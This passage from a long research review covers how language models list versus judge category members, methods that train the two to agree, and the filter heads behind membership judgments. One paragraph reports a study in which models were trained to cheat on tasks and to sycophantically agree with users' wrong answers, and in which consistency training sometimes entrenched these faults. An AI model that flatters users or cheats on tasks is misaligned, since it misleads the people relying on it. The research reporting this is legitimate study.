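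A more serious objection in the post is that nobody gave people the same items. Without that comparison, the claim that models fail in ways no human would is unsupported. Mancoridis and colleagues instead offer selected examples, some of them persuasive. GPT-4o correctly explained that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third. When asked for a third side to go with sides of 7 and 2, it then gave a length that broke this rule. Few people who understand the rule would do that. It is less clear that everyone who can define "accismus" (pretending to refuse something one wants) could reliably spot it in a poem. As the post points out, students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so it is doubtful that a correct definition guarantees understanding even in people. The post's author still guesses that people who gave correct definitions would fail less often than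 the models did.

Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection and tried stricter keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They then checked whether the model got ten further questions right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. They call the gain modest, but the test is demanding. A model that answered each question correctly 91% of the time would get all ten right only about 39% of the time.

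All nine models are now old. The closest retest is by Mancoridis and Hitzig, whose chance-corrected agreement is the incoherence score turned upside down:

incoherence = 1 − corrected agreement

On this scale, their ten models averaged 0.11 when they judged their own examples and 0.33 when they judged their own non-examples. The 2025 test used equal numbers of both, and the average of 0.11 and 0.33 is 0.22, the same as in 2025. The match is partly luck, because the concepts and prompts were different. Individual models also vary widely:

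| Model | Own examples | Own non-examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Mistral Large | 0.36 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

Four of these five score far below GPT-4o's 0.64 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.61. Most of the remaining inconsistency concerns non-examples. In the first column, which is more relevant to category listing, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 disagreed with only about 2% of their own examples. GPT-5.2 looks less consistent than GPT-5, but the standard errors on these scores are as high as 0.11, so the difference could be chance.

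Mancoridis and Hitzig also found that more self-consistent models more often repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors, even after adjusting for performance on ordinary benchmarks. This is a reason not to treat consistency as a goal in itself. The finding is only a correlation across ten models, but it fits R1's combination of a low incoherence score and a substantial error rate.

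Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, applied the potemkin idea to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which a solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, solved 63% to 89% of 400 such puzzles. Beger and colleagues then asked each model to use the same rule in five other ways:

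- write a program that carries out the rule
- decide which of five new pairs follow it
- create a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input

The models passed all five for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. Much of that drop comes from requiring five passes at once, and the test on new pairs was strict, since one wrong verdict out of five meant failure. Chance also matters, as GPT-5.4 passed 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in another, but only 146 in both.

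The stronger evidence of inconsistency is Beger and colleagues' finding that models which had written a correct program for a rule often contradicted that rule when they used it in another way. On 50 new puzzles, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. Team members had checked that at least one person could solve each new puzzle in the ordinary way, but they didn't take the other five tests, so there is no human baseline here either. Rules about colored grids are also very different from everyday categories, which appear millions of times in the text models are trained on.

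Extra reasoning can make a validator worse. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports 78 cases in which two reasoning models accepted a falsified definition that at least one non-reasoning model rejected. One definition described a standby element as starting up when a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary element. The suggested explanation is that the reasoning models filled in the missing part from background knowledge and so overlooked that it was missing. In other cases, a model identified the problem while reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The 78 cases don't show that reasoning hurts on average, because they come from a search for only this kind of failure. They do suggest that a reasoning model judging membership might accept a carrot as a fruit after recalling an unusual definition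 that allows it.

### Which direction the gap runs

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a result that seems to contradict the paradox. They wanted models to screen proposed answers to 500 questions that nobody had answered on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Those questions have no answer key, so they first tested the models on 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test that has one. Each model answered the questions and then judged other models' answers without seeing the key. Accuracy at judging grew faster than accuracy at answering from o3-mini to o4-mini to o3. The strongest, o3, answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers with 65% accuracy.

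These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because when most answers are wrong, a validator can score well just by rejecting everything. In a further test with 500 answers from five models, the published rates imply that only 65 answers were right, so rejecting everything would have scored 87%. The most accurate validator, which combined repeated checks by two models, scored 85.4%. It accepted about 40 answers, of which 16 were right.

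A fairer measure averages the share of right answers that a validator accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects. Blanket rejection then scores 50%, and so does guessing. For the simplest prompt, the published rates work out to:

| Validator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 91% | 11% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 97% | 13% | 55% |
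| o3 | 78% | 55% | 67% |

By this measure o3 does improve on o3-mini, which accepted nearly everything, but it was still a mediocre judge. The trend that Nie and colleagues describe therefore holds in a fairer comparison, at least between these two models. But a model that answered better didn't always judge better. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered more questions correctly than o3 but judged less accurately with the basic prompt. When the best validator screened answers to the unsolved questions, 144 questions had answers that passed. People checked 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10.

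*UQ* and the paradox can both be right because West and colleagues compare models with people, while Nie and colleagues compare weaker models with stronger ones. Validation could improve quickly from one model to the next and still lag behind what people can do. For a single model, the direction of the gap between generation and validation should depend mainly on how much freedom the generator has and how hard the validator's items are.

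Generation should look better than validation when many answers are acceptable and the model can choose among them. Suppose a model has learned ten fruits well and has to guess about 50 other items. It can always name a fruit correctly by picking one of the ten, but if it had to judge all 60 items, it would get only about 35 right because it couldn't avoid the doubtful ones. This would explain why models wrote convincing examples of psychological biases but often misjudged the Reddit posts.

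Validation should look better than generation when few answers are acceptable and each is easy to check. Thinking of a fruit whose name has nine letters and ends in "e" is harder than checking that "pineapple" qualifies. West and colleagues found this pattern in additional tests that asked GPT-4 for text meeting precise rules, such as a ten-word sentence with "soft", "beach" and "math" in fixed positions. GPT-4 was often better at judging whether its sentence met the rules than at writing one that did. The payoff tables in game theory were a similar case. Hard exam questions often are too, since a validator may reject an answer by finding one false step without knowing the right answer.

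Listing can be easier or harder than judging membership, depending on how much choice the request allows. A capable model will almost never fail to name one fruit, but a model that omits oganesson when asked for all seven noble gases may still accept it as one when asked. Scoring every candidate, as Rodriguez and colleagues did, is closer to asking for a complete list, because it tests whether the generator ranks rare members above non-members. By that standard, the validator was clearly better on Rosch's categories, even after the frequency correction. This is consistent with the high accuracy of the first few answers from the same kind of model, since "apple" can be a safe answer to a listing prompt even if the model ranks "quince" below "chair".

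## Training models to list and judge consistently

Three training methods aim to change what a model lists or accepts. They differ in what they do when the generator and the validator disagree:

| Method | What it trains on | What it is meant to change |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency fine-tuning | the model's own answers, where generator and validator agree | both |
| RankAlign | the generator's ranking of candidate answers | the validator |
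| FLORA | the validator's ranking, plus some correct labels | the generator |

The generator and the validator share their weights, so training on one kind of prompt can also change the answers to the other.

### Training on cases of agreement

Consistency fine-tuning, which Li and colleagues introduced along with their benchmark, needs a set of questions but no answer key. It works in rounds:

1. Ask the model each question, then ask it separately whether its answer is right.
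2. Discard every case in which the two responses disagree.
3. Train the original model to make the remaining responses more likely.
4. Repeat from step 1, using the newly trained model to produce the responses.

Training maximizes the average of this sum over the remaining cases:

log p(generator's response | generator's prompt) + log p(validator's response | validator's prompt)

The method trains on both responses if the model names an apple as a fruit and then confirms that apples are fruit. If the model names an olive but then denies that olives are fruit, the method discards both responses. The training data therefore doesn't indicate which answer about olives should change, so any improvement on olives has to carry over from other items.

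Discarding disagreements can make a model more accurate, because wrong answers are less likely to pass the check. Suppose the generator is right 70% of the time, and the validator accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 63 right ones and 9 wrong ones pass, so 87.5% of the training data is right. If the validator also accepted 90% of wrong answers, only 70% of the training data would be right, the same as without the filter.

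Li and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca-30B. These are averages over their six tasks, none of which involves categories:

| Training | Consistency | Generator quality | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 63.9% | 79.9% |
| One round | 85.9% | 76.4% | 87.2% |
| Two rounds | 93.0% | 77.5% | 88.3% |
| Three rounds | 94.1% | 73.9% | 88.4% |

The untrained model did better here than the 59.9% it scored on the benchmark, mainly because it reasoned step by step on the two arithmetic tasks. Training on all the responses without a filter left consistency at 63.4%, so the filter was needed. Training on the filtered responses also raised consistency from 65.9% to 87.1% when the model rewrote sentences in styles it hadn't trained on.

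Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first round, while consistency kept rising. The two diverged most clearly on a puzzle that asks the model to change one number in an equation so that it equals a target. Between the first and third rounds, consistency on this task rose from 82.4% to 97.0%, but the share of puzzles the generator solved fell from 63.1% to 47.5%. If both figures describe the same kind of attempt, the validator must have approved many wrong solutions. The validator was 96.3% accurate on this task, but that was presumably measured on a different set of solutions, because a validator that accurate would have rejected most of the generator's failures.

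The method also depends on how good the model already is. With the smaller Alpaca-7B, consistency at rewriting text in a given style rose from 60.7% to 82.2%, but the quality of the rewriting fell from 61.2% to 59.8%. Li and colleagues suspect that the smaller model's generator and validator agreed on too many bad answers for the filter to help.

Rodriguez and colleagues adapted the method to categories in 2025, for their hypernym test. Their candidate answers were fixed in advance, so they counted the generator and the validator as agreeing about a pair when both scores were above their own averages or both were below. The adapted method helped little. Gemma-2-2B's correlation fell from 76.4 to 73.0, and the share of its own top answers that it accepted fell from 92.7% to 81.2%. For Llama-3.2-3B, that share rose from 5.0% to 50.0%, but the correlation rose only from 78.5 to 79.0.

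### Training the validator to follow the generator

RankAlign uses the disagreements instead of discarding them. It starts with item-category pairs, such as olive–fruit and poodle–mammal, and needs no labels. The generator's score for each pair is the log probability of the category's name after the naming prompt. Rodriguez and colleagues drew two pairs at random and used them only if their scores differed by at least 2.5, which means that one category was at least 12 times as likely as the other. Call the pair with the higher generator score w and the other l. The loss, which training tries to make small, is:

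loss = −log σ( β [ log p(Yes | question about w) − log p(Yes | question about l) ] )

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the difference. When β is 1, the formula simplifies to:

loss = −log( p_w / (p_w + p_l) )

Here p_w and p_l are the validator's probabilities of Yes for the two pairs. After training, the validator's ranking of pairs is closer to the generator's ranking before training.

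For example, Gemma's generator readily calls olives fruit but seldom calls poodles mammals, so olive–fruit is w. If the validator gives Yes a probability of 0.3 for the olive question and 0.8 for the poodle question, the loss is 1.30. If training raises the first probability to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0.5, the loss drops to 0.44. The validator now answers correctly about olives, but it no longer favors the correct answer about poodles.

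Because p_w can't go above 1, training eventually lowers the loss mainly by pushing p_l down, even if both statements are true. The formula doesn't keep Yes more likely than No for true statements. Before training, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rated Yes more likely than No for 64.3% of the correct answers to trivia questions. As a result of this flaw, it did so for none of them after RankAlign, although the correlation between its generator and validator scores had risen from 19.3 to 65.4.

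On hypernyms, the results for Gemma-2-2B were much better:

| Training | Correlation, all pairs | Correct pairs | Incorrect pairs | Validator AUROC | Generator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 54.8 | 45.1 | 97.0 | 83.7 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.7 | 40.0 | 60.0 | 98.3 | 52.3 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 73.0 | 49.1 | 34.5 | 97.9 | 49.7 |
| RankAlign | 94.2 | 87.5 | 89.0 | 93.5 | 83.8 |
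| RankAlign reversed | 87.1 | 73.2 | 73.7 | 95.6 | 90.2 |

Plain fine-tuning trains the model to complete the naming prompt with the correct category and to answer Yes when asked about it. It raised the overall correlation by ten points but lowered the correlation among correct pairs by almost fifteen. It seems to have pushed the correct and incorrect pairs further apart without making the two rankings of the correct pairs more alike.

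RankAlign raised all three correlations by a wide margin, and Llama-3.2-3B showed nearly the same gain, from 78.5 to 95.0. But training also made the validator less accurate. It ranked a random incorrect pair above a random correct one 6.5% of the time, up from 3%, which Rodriguez and colleagues describe as a mild loss. They did not report how many correct hypernym pairs the trained validator accepts, which would be useful to know given the trivia results.

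The last column counts a category as the generator's answer if its name is among the 100 most likely next tokens. Half the test pairs are correct, so a model that put every category in the top 100 would score 50%. The data set has only 44 categories, and plain fine-tuning probably made nearly all of them likely after any item. The generator's ranking did improve, with the correct category moving much closer to the top.

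RankAlign trains only on yes/no questions, but it can still harm the generator. Rodriguez and colleagues measured this with the reciprocal rank, which is 100 if the correct answer is the model's most likely answer, 50 if it is the second most likely, and so on. On trivia, Gemma's average fell from 52.8 to 9.6. Adding a term that measures each probability relative to the original model's brought the average back up to 45.4 and raised the correlation from 56.8 to 67.5. On hypernyms, the same term made the results slightly worse.

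### New words, new wordings and other tasks

The standard split of the hypernym data is random, so most of the 44 categories would appear in both training and testing. A model could then do well just by learning how to treat each category's name. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore tried two stricter splits. One reserved ten categories of man-made things for testing, and the other allowed no category or item to appear in both training and testing.

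| Split | No training | Plain fine-tuning | RankAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 76.4 | 86.7 | 94.2 |
| No shared categories | 81.8 | 85.0 | 92.3 |
| No shared categories or items | 75.9 | 82.2 | 93.3 |

Almost all of the gain remained, which is good evidence that RankAlign changes how the validator relates to the generator in general, at least within this task. In a further test that supports this conclusion, Gemma's correlation among incorrect pairs rose from 45.1 to 71.4 after training on correct pairs alone.

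Changing the wording of the prompts lowered the trained model's scores more. It reached 92.0 with the shorter "poodles are a kind of", but only 80.3 with "I love poodles and other" and 76.6 with the long sentence about a teacher. Each figure is at least 11 points above the untrained model's. But among correct pairs, the correlation for "I love poodles and other" was only 43.9, about half of what RankAlign achieved with the prompts used in training.

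Transfer to other tasks was unreliable. The table gives the change in Gemma-2-2B's correlation when the researchers trained it on one task and tested it on another:

| Trained on | Hypernyms | Synonyms | Next word | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernyms | – | +13.4 | −10.9 | +19.7 |
| Synonyms | +4.5 | – | +7.8 | +17.6 |
| Next word | −6.8 | −26.5 | – | −21.4 |
| Trivia | −20.3 | −18.6 | +1.9 | – |

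Training on trivia made Gemma less consistent about categories. Llama-3.2-3B's hypernym correlation hardly changed, and its synonym correlation rose by 15.3. Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that trivia and next-word prediction are too hard and too varied to change a model systematically. They also tested whether the problem was that those two data sets lacked wrong answers, but adding some barely helped.

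Even where transfer worked, it could make the validator worse. Training on synonyms raised Gemma's hypernym correlation to 80.9 but lowered its validator's AUROC from 97.0 to 91.5, a bigger drop than training on hypernyms directly caused.

### Training the generator to follow the validator

FLORA (Frequency-corrected Learning of Ordered Rank Alignment) works in the opposite direction, using the corrected listing score. Rodriguez and colleagues gave it categories with lists of candidate members, some labelled as correct or incorrect. They took these from published norms and held out Rosch's ten categories for testing.

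Each training example consists of two candidates for the same category, such as quince and chair for "fruit". The validator scores both, and the method uses them only if their probabilities of Yes differ by more than a set margin. Call the candidate with the higher validator score y⁺ and the other y⁻. The main part of the loss is:

preference loss = −log σ( s(y⁺) − s(y⁻) )

The score s is the corrected listing score, in either its negative-prompt or its unconditional version.

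In the earlier example with invented numbers, chair was twice as likely as quince after the listing prompt, so the uncorrected loss would be log 3, or 1.10. Training on that loss would push the model to make a rare word more likely than a common one. After correction, quince is already far ahead and the loss is about 0.0001, so training on this pair leaves the model almost unchanged.

FLORA adds two terms for items with labels:

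total loss = preference loss − λ_G Σ log p(member | listing prompt) − λ_V Σ log p(correct verdict | yes/no question)

The first sum covers only labelled members, and the second covers all labelled items. λ_G and λ_V set how much each term counts. The output is a model trained to list items in the order its validator ranks them, to produce known members, and to answer Yes or No correctly about the labelled items.

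Labels also restrict which pairs the method uses. The higher-ranked candidate can't be a known non-member, and the lower-ranked one can't be a known member. If the validator wrongly ranked chair above quince, the labels would exclude that pair. They would also exclude apple and quince, since training on either order would push down a correct answer. When both candidates have labels, the only pairs left rank a member above a non-member. On these pairs, FLORA is close to ordinary supervised training, and the validator's ranking affects only which pairs are included.

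These are the results for Gemma-2-9b-it on Rosch's categories. All the listing scores include a frequency correction, whatever the training method:

| Training | Generator AUROC | Correlation | Validator AUROC | Validator accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.2 | 48.0 | 94.9 | 87.1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 88.1 | 64.0 | 95.0 | 85.3 |
| Consistency fine-tuning | 85.3 | 50.8 | 94.7 | 80.1 |
| RankAlign | 91.6 | 75.2 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
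| FLORA, unconditional correction | 92.5 | 73.8 | 94.5 | 84.6 |
| FLORA, negative-prompt correction | 92.3 | 72.2 | 94.6 | 84.9 |

FLORA improved the model a great deal, but it did not meaningfully outperform RankAlign on categories. Its best generator AUROC was 0.9 points higher than RankAlign's and its best correlation was 1.4 points lower, but both differences are smaller than FLORA's standard errors. With Qwen-3.5-9B, the two methods tied on AUROC at 88.2, and RankAlign's correlation was one point higher. Plain fine-tuning on labelled examples produced more than half of Gemma's improvement on both measures.

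The correction seems to have contributed little to the training itself. When Rodriguez and colleagues left it out of the loss but still applied it at test time, the AUROC fell from 92.5 to 90.9 and the correlation from 73.8 to 73.1. On Python exercises, the same change lowered the AUROC from 94.2 to 87.9 and the correlation from 76.3 to 60.2. Length may explain the difference. A program's score is the sum of the log probabilities of many tokens, so it can vary a lot for reasons unrelated to correctness. Most fruit names are short, so the correction has less of this variation to remove.

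It is also unclear whether RankAlign trained the generator to follow the validator in this comparison, or the reverse. Rodriguez and colleagues list three differences from FLORA: RankAlign had no frequency correction in training, could compare candidates from different prompts, and had no terms for labelled examples. They don't list direction as a difference, so their 2026 version may well have trained the generator to follow the validator, as FLORA does. We therefore can't credit the score of 75.2 to the original direction.

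Rodriguez and colleagues write in a caption that FLORA "preserves or improves validator accuracy across all five settings". But in their table, accuracy on categories falls from 87.1 to 84.6 for Gemma and from 87.9 to 86.8 for Qwen with the unconditional correction. Gemma's drop is about one standard error (2.5 before training and 2.4 after), so it could easily be chance. However, every method in the table lowered Gemma's accuracy, and the standard errors partly reflect differences in difficulty between categories. Comparing accuracy before and after training on each category would be a more sensitive test. "No clear loss" would be a fair summary for categories. The claim of improvement fits the Python exercises, where accuracy rose by about 14 to 17 points for Gemma-4-31b-it.

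### Which side should teach the other

In 2025, Rodriguez and colleagues said that the choice between training the generator and training the validator may depend on which is less accurate and on what the model is for. They preferred to train the validator because this gave the higher correlation. They suggested that this works better because the generator's probabilities are better calibrated, meaning that they more closely match how often the answers are right. Models are often well calibrated after learning to predict text, but they can lose some of this calibration in later training, which also gives them much of their ability to judge answers.

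A simpler explanation is that the validator is probably easier to adjust than the generator, whichever ranking is closer to the truth. A validator only has to move probability between Yes and No to match the generator's ranking, while a generator has to rearrange probability among thousands of words to match the validator's.

For someone who wants accuracy on categories, the reverse direction, in which the generator learns from the validator, looks better. It raised Gemma-2-2B's accuracy at naming categories from 83.7 to 90.2, and the validator's AUROC fell by 1.4 points, compared with 3.5 in the original direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the generator's accuracy rose from 84.7 to 90.8 and the validator's AUROC stayed at 95.9. That model's correlation reached 93.5, which was 1.5 points lower than in the original direction. The label "V2G" means training the generator in one of the 2025 methods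 and training the validator in another.

The case is even stronger for listing, because the validator does much better than the generator on Rosch's categories before training. By 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were choosing tasks on which the validator outperformed the generator, and they excluded any model whose validator had an AUROC of 65 or less.

*The Future of Facts* suggests why the validator might be ahead. It taught eight open models invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and tested them as training went on. The models could verify a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the old ones collapsed, while their ability to verify them declined more slowly. Larger models seem to behave similarly with facts that are not widely covered. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT-5.4 gave the right score only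 half the time, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. If category knowledge works the same way, a model would learn to recognize quince as a fruit well before it began to list it, and it would be natural to use the model's membership judgments to train its listing.

The same experiments also produced a case where training the generator to match the validator would make it worse. After the researchers replaced a fact's answer with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both the old and the new. A similar problem could arise when a category's membership changes. A model trained on text from before and after Pluto's reclassification might list eight planets but still accept Pluto as one. Training its generator to match its validator could put Pluto back on the list. Most everyday categories, such as fruit and furniture, don't change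 like this, so the problem should be rare for them.

### Agreement on an error

Without labels, none of these methods can detect an error that the generator and the validator share, such as calling a whale a fish. Consistency fine-tuning would keep the example and train on it. A ranking method would have nothing to correct, because the generator and the validator would both give "whale" a high score. FLORA could correct the mistake only if someone had labelled the example.

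Asking the model again may not reveal the error either. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as one where the model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same thing. Such an error could go undetected by both repeated listing and a yes/no check.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should train models for consistency much more widely than they do, but not for consistency alone. A model could satisfy a consistency measure with useless behavior, for example by becoming so cautious that it never says anything it could contradict. They recommend maximizing a sum such as:

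L(θ) + λ · E[φ]

L(θ) measures how well a model with weights θ does on ordinary training data, φ is higher when related answers are consistent, and λ sets the weight given to consistency. FLORA has this form, and its first term comes from the labelled examples. RankAlign's loss has only the consistency term, which helps explain how training with it could make a model reject every correct trivia answer while the correlation rose.

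Training for consistency can strengthen a fault, as Africa and Mani (2026) found in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They trained open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in specific ways, then applied seven consistency methods. None of the seven is among the three described here, though one has the model grade its own answers. The methods usually reduced the models' tendency to cheat on tasks, but they more often increased than reduced sycophancy, here meaning agreement with a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Sycophancy fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

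Africa and Mani propose that consistency training tends to remove faults that vary with the prompt and reinforce faults that are stable. For methods that sample several answers and keep the one with the highest score, they prove that selection makes errors more common when higher-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong, and rarer when they are less likely to be wrong. Selection would do harm, for example, if a validator scored whales higher than eels as examples of fish. In their experiments, much of the reduction in cheating came from training models on their own outputs without selecting among them.

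Mancoridis and Hitzig found that, in medicine, more consistent models repeated more of the errors on the physicians' list. This held only when comparing different models, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict errors on that concept (p = 0.66). The result therefore gives no reason to expect that training a model to be more consistent would make it less accurate.

### What nobody has tested

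FLORA's results concern how a model scores a fixed set of candidates, and Rodriguez and colleagues say they haven't shown an effect on the model's single most likely answer. After training, a model could rank quince above chair and still answer "apple" whenever it is asked for a fruit. The part of FLORA's training objective that uses labelled members rewards the model for producing any correct item, which might spread its answers more widely, but the tests don't measure this. The tests also use only one wording of the listing prompt and one of the yes/no question, so it isn't known whether FLORA works better on new wordings than RankAlign does.

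The models are small by current standards. The largest model trained on categories with these methods has nine billion parameters. The largest in the FLORA experiments, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma, was trained only on Python exercises. All three methods require access to a model's weights, so outside researchers can't try them on the strongest closed models. Those models probably make fewer mistakes about everyday categories, which would leave less for the training to fix. It is harder to guess whether they would improve on borderline items, partly because FLORA treats every candidate as correct or incorrect, and an olive isn't clearly either to the people who wrote the norms.

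## How a model finds category members in a given list

Researchers can more easily see how a model applies a category when the prompt contains the items, because the model doesn't have to recall members. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that list a few items, such as bus, peach, scooter, phone and pen, and then continue "Find the fruit in the options presented above. Answer:". The model has to work out which item is a fruit, as a validator does, and then name it, as a generator does.

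Most of their results come from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, which answers 99% of these prompts correctly.

### Queries, keys and attention heads

For each token in a prompt, a model keeps a long row of numbers, called the token's representation, that holds the information it has computed about that token so far. The model updates this representation in each of its layers, and Llama-70B has 80 layers. Each layer has many attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from one token's representation to another's.

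A head computes a query from the representation of the token that will receive information, and a key from the representation of each token that could supply it. It multiplies the query and a key entry by entry and adds up the results, so a query and key that match well get a high score. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight on token i = exp(q · k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q · k_j / √d)

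Here q is the query, k_i is the key of token i, and d is the number of entries in each. Suppose the scaled score q · k_i / √d is 4 for "peach" and 0 for the other four items. Ignoring the rest of the prompt, "peach" gets a weight of 54.6 / 58.6, or 93%. Nearly all the information the head passes on then comes from that token, and researchers say the head "attends to" it.

When Llama-70B reaches the colon after "Answer", certain heads in its middle layers attend mostly to the one fruit in the list. If the prompt asks for a vehicle, the same heads attend to the vehicle. Sen Sharma and colleagues call them filter heads, after a standard programming function that returns the items in a list that meet a given condition.

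### Moving a query into another prompt

A head can attend to "peach" without affecting the answer. To find out what the filter heads cause, Sen Sharma and colleagues used activation patching, which means copying internal activity from one run of a model into another and observing what changes. Their conference slides give an example:

1. Run the model on a list of cherry, knife, pants and ambulance, followed by a request for the fruit. Save the filter heads' queries at the end of the prompt.
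2. Run it on a second list (binder, peach, watch, scooter and phone), followed by a request for the vehicle. The model answers "scooter".
3. Run the second prompt again, but replace the filter heads' queries with the saved ones.

If the saved queries encode the request for a fruit, the model should now answer "peach", even though the prompt still asks for a vehicle. It can't be repeating its answer to the first prompt, because the second list has no cherry.

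The causality score is the share of prompt pairs in which patching makes the item requested in the first prompt's question the most probable item in the second list. Llama-70B scored 0.863 on object categories, over 512 pairs. Without patching, the score would be about zero, because Sen Sharma and colleagues used only prompts that the model answered correctly.

Patching a single head usually wasn't enough because other heads compensated, so the researchers searched for a group of heads that worked together. They gave every head an on/off switch and trained the switches to make the right item more probable after patching, with a penalty for each head turned on. This selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the total. Patching 79 random heads scored 0.00, and patching the same number of heads from other known task-related types scored at most 0.08.

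If the answer to the first prompt is "cherry", the saved query might represent only a cherry rather than the whole category, and a peach would still match it better than a watch would. Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with first prompts that had no right answer, such as a list with no fruit followed by a request for one. The score was still 0.80, so the query can't depend on the model having found a particular fruit.

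The queries carry some information about the answer's position in the first list. When patching failed, the model sometimes chose the item in the same position in the second list. The researchers reduced this effect by averaging the queries from several versions of the first prompt, each with the answer in a different position. This raised the scores by 7 to 10 points, and the 0.863 includes this increase.

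### Other questions, formats and languages

Sen Sharma and colleagues found the heads using object categories, then tested the same heads on other kinds of question. They repeated the main experiments with Gemma-2-27B, a Google model:

| What the question asks for | Llama-70B | Gemma-27B |
|---|---|---|
| an object of some category | 0.863 | 0.824 |
| a person of some profession | 0.836 | 0.770 |
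| a landmark in some country | 0.576 | 0.410 |
| a person of some nationality | 0.504 | 0.305 |
| a word that rhymes with another | 0.041 | 0.018 |

The filter heads pick out actors nearly as well as fruit and vehicles. But they have almost no effect on rhymes, and the model answered all the rhyming prompts in the test correctly, so it must find rhymes in some other way. The heads also don't show their usual attention pattern when a question is about letter counts or alphabetical order. They seem to compare meanings, which is what judging category membership requires.

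The middling scores for countries and nationalities may be due more to the items than to the queries. When the prompt began with an instruction to recall the people's nationalities, Llama-70B's score rose from 0.504 to 0.625, and a similar instruction raised the landmark score to 0.670. The instructions probably led the model to add the relevant fact to each item's representation before the filter heads used it.

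A query also works in a different language from the one it came from. In Gemma-27B, a query from an English prompt scored 0.852 when used in a Thai prompt, and one from a Hindi prompt scored 0.787 in an English prompt. Scores ranged from 0.760 to 0.852 across all 25 pairings of English, Spanish, French, Hindi and Thai. Switching between a list on one line and a bulleted list also made little difference, so the query doesn't depend on the English word "fruit" or on one layout.

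The researchers also added the query for one category to the query for another, such as fruit and vehicle, and patched the sum into a prompt where only one item belonged to either category. Llama-70B chose that item 65% of the time. If the sum had preserved only one of the two queries, and each was the relevant one equally often, the model should have succeeded at most about 50% of the time.

### The information in each item

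A query for "fruit" can pick out the peach only if the peach's key reflects that it is a fruit. To test this, Sen Sharma and colleagues patched in the query for "fruit" as before, then swapped the keys of the peach and an unrelated item, such as the watch. The watch belongs to neither the patched query's category (fruit) nor the prompt's (vehicle). If the keys carry the category information, the filter heads should now attend to the watch, and the model should answer "watch". The model chose the unrelated item in 432 of 552 cases (78.3%). The researchers used only items with single-token names, which makes the swap simple.

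A head computes each key from the token's own representation, so this result shows that the information about the peach is in the peach's representation. Another experiment suggests that the model computes this information the same way regardless of the rest of the prompt. The researchers replaced each list item's representation with one from neutral text that mentioned the same item without asking about it. When the question came after the list, the model still got 96% of the prompts right. It seems to add the fact that a peach is a fruit when it reads "peach", before any question makes that fact relevant.

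The filter heads may then pass on both the chosen item's identity and its place in the list. When the researchers copied the heads' outputs from one prompt to another that had the same items in a different order, two items became more probable: the first prompt's answer and the item that had taken that answer's position in the second prompt. The researchers consider this experiment somewhat inconclusive.

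Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, examined the match between queries and keys more closely. They multiplied every entry of a query by every entry of a key, which gives a table of products, and compared the average tables for matching and non-matching pairs:

ΔC = average of q kᵀ when the categories match − average of q kᵀ when they differ

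The subtraction removes what the two kinds of pair have in common, leaving the part that depends on the category. In filter heads of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, this part occupies only a few dimensions, and queries and keys for the same category align in those dimensions. The original study covered only Llama and Gemma, so the Qwen result extends the finding to a third family of models. However, the researchers chose the categories before looking for them, so the method can't show that the model uses exactly these categories.

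The match between query and key can also serve as a classifier that needs no training. Sen Sharma and colleagues took one filter head and saved its query for each of 16 categories. To classify an item, they computed its key and chose the category whose query matched best:

predicted category = the c for which q_c · (W_K h) is highest

Here h is the item's representation and W_K is the matrix the head uses to turn representations into keys. The reported accuracy is strong on 238 objects, where guessing would be right about 6% of the time. In selected examples, filter heads also attend to the false sentences in a paragraph when the model is asked which statements are false, but these examples don't measure how often this works.

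Research on the generator–validator gap could use this classifier's score as a third measure, alongside the listing probability and the yes/no answer. An olive's score for "fruit" would depend less directly on how common the word "olive" is, and not at all on a preference for the word "No". But the classifier as tested only picks the best of 16 categories. To judge membership, it would need a cutoff, and borderline items would be as hard to judge as they are for a validator. Sen Sharma and colleagues didn't compare its scores with typicality ratings or with the model's own yes/no answers.

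### Selecting an item and checking for one

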